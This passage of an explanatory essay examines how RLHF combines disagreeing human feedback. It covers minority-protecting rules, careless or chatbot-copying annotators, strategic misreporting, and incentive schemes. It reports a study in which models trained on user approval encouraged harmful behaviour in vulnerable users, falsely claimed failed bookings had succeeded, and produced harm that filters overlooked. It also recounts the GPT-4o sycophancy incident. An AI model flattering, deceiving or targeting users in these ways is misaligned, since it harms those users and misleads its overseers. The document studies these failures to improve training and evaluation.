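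choose the policy that maximises the smallest of the groups' average rewards.

In the earlier example, 80% of users value a general answer at 1 and an answer about grants at 0, while the other 20% value them at 0 and 10. If the policy gives the grant answer a share q of the time, the majority's average reward is 1 − q and the minority's is 10q. The lower of these two averages is highest when they are equal, which happens when q = 1/11. The policy then gives the grant answer about 9% of the time, compared with almost never under ordinary training, and each group's average reward is 0.91.

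The result depends on the zero point of each group's scale, which can't be inferred from comparisons. The table gives the best share under three zero points that all fit the same comparisons. In the last row, the rule compares the groups' gains over a starting policy that gives each answer half the time.

| Zero point for the scores | How often the policy gives the grant answer |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 9% |
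| One point added to all the minority's scores | 0% |
| Each group's average under the starting policy | 50% |

With the extra point, the minority never looks worse off than the majority, so the policy serves only the majority. In the last case, neither group can gain without the other losing, so training leaves the policy unchanged. Shirali and colleagues rejected such rules for these reasons. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs information beyond comparisons, such as ratings on a scale that everyone uses the same way.

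The rule also does not account for the size of the groups. That protects a small minority, but it also means that two people with an unusual taste, or a cluster that exists only by chance, can make the policy worse for everyone else. Small groups have the least precise reward models, so a group may look worst off only because it has the least data.

A developer could avoid choosing one compromise by giving each user the policy trained for the group they resemble. That requires asking users about their preferences or learning from their past choices, and new users still need a default. It also works better for preferences that affect only the user, such as answer length, than for those that affect other people, such as whether the model will help someone harass a neighbour. The developer therefore has to decide which preferences users may set for themselves.

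### Which method fits which disagreement?

| Method | Data it needs | What it assumes about disagreement | What happens to a consistent minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights | Ideally, who gave each label; for RGPO, also several labels per pair | There is one right answer, and dissent is error | Its labels lose weight or count against its own choices |
| Signed trust | Who gave each label, and a majority with the right goal | Everyone should share one goal | The method ignores or reverses its labels |
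| Distribution of scores | Ordinary comparisons | An output's value varies between judgements | It widens the range of scores, which matters only if the developer ranks cautiously |
| Distribution with bar labels | Comparisons, plus labels of bad, normal or good | The same, with a common scale for good and bad | The same, but the spread has a definite scale |
| Reward models for groups | Many comparisons from each person | People fall into a few groups with stable preferences | It gets its own reward model, if the algorithm finds it |

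The distributional methods need the least information about annotators but also reveal the least about them. A wide spread could come from two groups with opposing values or from people who answer at random. A cautious developer may want to avoid the output in both cases, but the spread doesn't show whether better instructions would remove the disagreement.

Weighting annotators by reliability is easiest to defend for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a reply follows an explicit instruction. Most datasets mix such questions with matters of taste, so one reliability score per person covers both. An annotator who is excellent at spotting factual errors but prefers an unusual style would therefore get less weight on factual questions too. If annotators answered separate questions about accuracy and style, a developer could estimate their reliability on accuracy and keep their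 disagreement about style.

Developers can also combine the approaches by finding groups first and then estimating reliability within each one. Chhan and colleagues did something similar by taking separate votes within each group, but their simulated annotators all judged the same clips. With real annotators who judge different items, developers would need enough data from each person to distinguish a careful member of a small group from a careless member of a large one.

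## What happens when feedback is careless, strategic or easy to exploit?

Methods that learn from disagreement work best when each label is somebody's honest judgement. But annotators sometimes click without reading, hand the work to a chatbot, or exaggerate to get the result they want. Even honest feedback can train a model badly if people approve of answers that are bad for them. Random mistakes do the least harm because they mostly cancel out. Errors that many people share push the model in one direction, and collecting more of the same feedback doesn't correct them.

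### Guessing, sabotage and habit

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) quoted an anonymous contractor who had trained models for several AI companies. The contractor admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

Whether careless annotators make a difference depends on how they choose. Suppose 65% of careful annotators prefer a short answer to a long one. The table shows how often the short answer wins when some annotators are careless.

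| Careless share of the pool | They guess | They pick the answer they think is worse | They always pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 59% | 52% |
| 40% | 59% | 53% | 39% |

A saboteur does twice as much damage as someone who guesses, but neither changes which answer wins here. A shared habit of always picking the longer answer does, once just over 23% of the pool has it. Optimisation then magnifies the difference. With a drift penalty of 0.1, a policy that starts out giving both answers equally often ends up giving the short answer 99% of the time if a fifth of the pool guesses. That falls to 69% if a fifth always picks the longer answer, and to 1% if two-fifths do.

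These calculations assume that many people judge the same pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label, so no other annotator could outvote a careless one. The reward model could still correct some of those labels by learning from similar pairs. This works for random errors because they don't consistently favor one kind of answer. Similarly, random reversals in control tasks mainly increased the amount of data needed. Learning from similar pairs doesn't correct a preference for length, because one answer is longer in almost every pair and the same error recurs.

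The contractor was therefore probably right about the effect of one person guessing among hundreds, but that reasoning fails if the job encourages hundreds of people to take the same shortcut.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Asking an AI model which answer is better is one such shortcut. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, some of them on projects with more than 10,000 people. All three said reviewers were not allowed to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One admitted to using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

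Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

Some of OpenAI's trainers used AI, but the evidence doesn't show how many. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is only an impression. The article also covers several kinds of work, including written critiques, so it doesn't show what share of preference comparisons came from AI.

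Other online work may be less affected. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covered a study by the recruitment website Prolific, which found that chatbots were not yet a serious problem in its surveys. But the human participants all had high approval ratings, so they were probably more reliable than average. To test its detection, Prolific also had five AI systems complete the survey 25 times each. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth College political scientist who had shown that AI could infiltrate surveys, pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and said outsiders could not verify it without access to the company's checking tool, which they had not been given.

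OpenAI's projects relied on human reviewers to catch AI use. According to the documents Cox obtained, reviewers were not allowed to use automatic detectors, which the documents called unreliable. They looked for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and were told to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They also could not tell people why they suspected them, since those people might then learn to hide the signs.

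Most of these clues are in written work. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves no prose to inspect. The contractor could also hide how quickly the chatbot answered by waiting a few minutes before clicking.

### How a shared tool produces agreement

Annotators' use of AI is hard to detect from preference labels, partly because it makes the labels look better. Suppose five annotators, each right 70% of the time, judge questions that have a correct answer. A chatbot is also right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Some of the annotators start copying the chatbot's choices.

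| Annotators who copy the chatbot | Average agreement between two annotators | Majority vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 84% |
| Two of five | 62% | 78% |
| Three of five | 71% | 70% |
| All five | 100% | 70% |

The majority vote became less accurate even though no individual did, because the copied votes all contain the same mistakes. Once three of the five people copy the chatbot, its answer determines every vote, and the developer is paying five people for one opinion. Agreement rises as more people copy, and correcting it for chance would not reveal the problem.

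Common quality checks would also favour annotators who copy a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot usually gives the same answer twice, these annotators will pass a test that repeats questions to catch inattentive people. Methods that weight annotators by reliability would give them more influence, because their labels match one another.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions can make people's labels more alike. They hired 410 people to sort excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and local services. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the form.

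When the five annotators worked without help, a majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested, and all five chose 8%. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. All five chose 38% of the suggested themes when the form highlighted them. Annotators still followed the suggestions when told that they came from AI.

The suggestions also changed what one would conclude about New Yorkers from the data. The majority of unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. With text suggestions, the count was 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

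People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding. They didn't finish faster either, though they had an extra question to answer about the suggestions. So people can adopt the AI's view even when they read each excerpt and intend to check its work.

Using different chatbots might not make labels much more independent. Schroeder and colleagues scored how well sets of labels matched on a scale from 0 to 1, with missed themes and wrong themes both lowering the score. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the majority labels of unaided annotators, but the two models scored 0.62 against each other. GPT-4's score rose to 0.79 when the researchers compared it with people who had seen its suggestions. A reward model's test score could be inflated in the same way if the people who supply the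 test labels use AI.

The size of the effect may differ in RLHF because the experiment involved sorting text by theme, not choosing between chatbot answers, and the researchers showed the suggestions openly. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or several alternatives might reduce the effect, and that experts may be harder to sway than crowd workers.

A developer could also check whether annotators are copying a chatbot's choices by adding pairs on which popular chatbots are known to choose badly. Annotators who repeatedly make the same mistakes as the chatbots are probably using one. This works only when one choice is clearly wrong, because on a question of taste a copied label looks like an ordinary opinion.

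Developers sometimes choose to use AI feedback, in which case they know which model produced it and can test that model and write its instructions. When annotators secretly use AI, the developer pays human rates for judgements from an unknown model with unknown instructions, and records them as the views of a variety of people.

### Exaggerating to move an average

An annotator who reads everything carefully may still misreport their opinion to influence the result. Suppose three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their honest ratings are 3, 3 and 6, which average 4. If the third person reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.3, closer to the 6 they wanted.

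The other two can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average down to 3.3. Nobody can then move the average closer to their own view by changing their answer. But the developer has recorded scores of 0, 0 and 10, which look like a deep conflict even though the three people held fairly similar views.

Using the median would remove the incentive to exaggerate in this case. The median of 3, 3 and 6 is 3, and it stays at 3 if the third person reports 10. The drawback is that the third person's view has no effect on the result.

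In plain comparisons, people can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer, but they can still misreport which answer they prefer. In the earlier example with three answers, B had the highest Borda count although 60% of people ranked A > B > C. If just over a third of those people claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose enough comparisons to put A first.

Ordinary contractors have little reason to go to this trouble, since each is one of thousands and may never use the finished model. People have more reason to if they care about the outcome and know how the developer will combine the answers. Members of the representative panels that Coyne would give authority over contested questions fit this description well.

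### Can a developer make honesty pay?

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, studied annotators who divide 100% of their support among the possible answers instead of picking one. The researchers combine these opinions with a family of rules:

combined support for answer a ∝ [P₁(a)^α + P₂(a)^α + … + P_N(a)^α]^(1/α).

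Here P₁(a) to P_N(a) are the shares that the N people give to the answer, and the developer chooses α. An α of 1 gives the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, each answer's support approaches the smallest share anyone gives it. The researchers prove that, under the Plackett–Luce model and with a common lower limit on everyone's rewards, these rules correspond to ways of combining the rewards themselves, and the limiting case protects whoever is worst off.

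In their example, one person gives answer 1 a share of 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The first person then falsely reports a share of about 87%. The table shows the effect on answer 1's combined support.

| Rule | Five annotators | 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% → 33% | 20.4% → 20.7% |
| Lowest support for each answer | 33% → 60% | 33% → 60% |

Under the plain average, a larger pool dilutes the false report. The other rule, meant to protect an unhappy minority, gives the most weight to whoever likes an answer least. Claiming to like answer 1 more also means claiming to like answer 2 less, so one dishonest person gets exactly the result they wanted, however many people disagree.

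Park and colleagues propose attaching a cost to each person's report, chosen so that honesty is always the best strategy. They assume that people want the combined opinion to be close to their own and that any cost subtracts directly from their satisfaction. Under these assumptions, they prove that people will report truthfully and that the mechanism's way of combining reports maximises a measure of the group's overall welfare.

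The idea comes from auction theory, where a classic rule charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else. In the example of the three caution ratings, suppose each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the average and their own view. Without the third person, the average would be 3 and the other two would be fully satisfied. The table shows what happens when the third person, whose honest view is 6, gives different answers.

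| Report | Average | Own dissatisfaction | Charge for the others' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 11.3 |

Exaggerating moves the average toward what the person wants, but they lose more than they gain. The honest answer gives them the lowest total of any possible report, and a similar calculation holds for the other two people.

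This classic rule is awkward for RLHF because it charges sincere dissenters more. When everyone is honest, the person with the unusual view pays 2 and the other two pay 0.5 each. A developer could pay everyone a flat fee large enough to cover the charges, but dissenters would still earn less.

The rule also relies on people caring about the result. A contractor who doesn't care loses nothing by reporting 3, the view that the others already share. Their best strategy is to guess what everyone else will answer, so a system designed to stop exaggeration could lead careless annotators to conform. The rule would suit a panel with a stake in the outcome better than a large paid workforce.

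Incentives like these also can't protect against someone who values the damage more than the money, such as an attacker who poisons the feedback to implant harmful behaviour.

### When a few users reward harmful answers

Some people honestly approve of answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a model on approval from such users. The training method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, the kind of feedback that chatbot companies get for free.

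Language models played the users in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to disapprove if the chatbot mentioned the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and had a good experience if they did.
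- In political conversations, users approved of agreement with their views.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour and falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At this stage every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a dependent, easily persuaded group that approved of encouragement and an independent group that approved of good advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the trained model encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

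A majority vote would have protected the 2% of users who were dependent, but training did not reward the model for treating everyone alike. Suppose dependent users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns approval 98% of the time, and giving everyone encouragement earns it 2% of the time. A model that can distinguish the groups can earn approval every time by giving each group the response it approves of.

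The model could do this because each conversation began with some background about the user. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible. Cues in the prompt had helped reward models handle conflicting labels in the earlier experiments on hidden context, but here they let the model find the people whose approval was easiest to get.

A model has less opportunity to do this with paid annotators, because it usually has no information about who will judge an answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, such as trust in a confident tone. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who converse with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowd workers did, because their messages can reveal something about them.

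### Why the attempted fixes fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, but even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become. The added data did little in the therapy setting possibly because it contained few conversations like the ones users were rewarding, and so taught the model to behave well in other kinds of conversation.

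They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then began to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had more difficulty recognising this as harmful.

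GPT-4o-mini also did most of the scoring in the final evaluation. A model that had learned to produce harm that GPT-4o-mini overlooked would also score better there, so the filters may have worked less well than the scores suggest.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When 2% of users were easily persuaded, the models scored the same as before training. Someone reviewing a random sample of 100 real conversations could also miss the problem, because the sample would include no such user about 13% of the time. A standard test that gives the model no cues about the user would not reveal the problem, however many questions it included. Williams and colleagues recommend examining suspicious answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

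The study shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, language models played all the users, and the trained models are small by current standards. The difference between the two groups of users was also sharper than it would be in real life. But the 2% result makes the assumption about users easier to accept, because only a small minority need to reward harmful answers, as long as something in their messages distinguishes them from other users.

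### What thumbs-up data did to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25th, changed the model's system prompt late on the 27th, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

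Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are annotators whom nobody recruited or instructed. They rate answers to their own questions by their own standards, usually before finding out how good the advice was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while the company was still investigating, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

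OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2nd. According to this account, the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memories of past conversations, and brought in more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

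A small change in the relative weights of the signals can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher, and the two signals' weights add up to one.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer's lead | Share of honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.025 | 92% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |
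| 45% | −0.025 | 8% |

The last column assumes an even starting policy and a drift penalty of 0.01. OpenAI's statements don't include the actual weights, so these numbers only illustrate how a signal that is useful at a low weight can reverse the model's behaviour when that weight increases slightly.

OpenAI can establish from its own records that the update included the new thumbs signal, that the model became more flattering, and that the company withdrew the update. It is less certain about the cause. It calls its account an early assessment, writes that each change "may have played a part", and says user feedback likely amplified the flattery. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not report in either statement that it trained a version of the update without the thumbs signal, which would have helped to separate that signal's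 effect from those of the other changes.

Thumbs-up data therefore probably contributed to the incident, but it can't reasonably be called the sole cause. The incident also isn't a confirmed case of what Williams and colleagues simulated, because OpenAI described a general shift in the model's behaviour and didn't say in either statement that training had taught the model to single out vulnerable users.

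### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to check for flattery. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

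The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and by which answers people preferred. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in the trial, so a model that has learned to flatter will pass. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing that relying on approval was the problem. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

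OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users more control over the model's personality.

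Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate click, but it is slower to measure and harder to trace back to a particular answer. Someone who stays satisfied for months may simply have become dependent on the chatbot. More personalisation could help people who dislike flattery switch it off, but it could also tell the model more about who welcomes it, the kind of information that made targeting possible in the simulated therapy conversations.

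Cox reported that OpenAI also pays hundreds of contractors, on a project called Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, partly on whether they are too sycophantic. These ratings can correct for what users like to hear only if the contractors judge the answers themselves. A contractor who asks a chatbot whether an answer is too flattering may be relying on a model that is also sycophantic.
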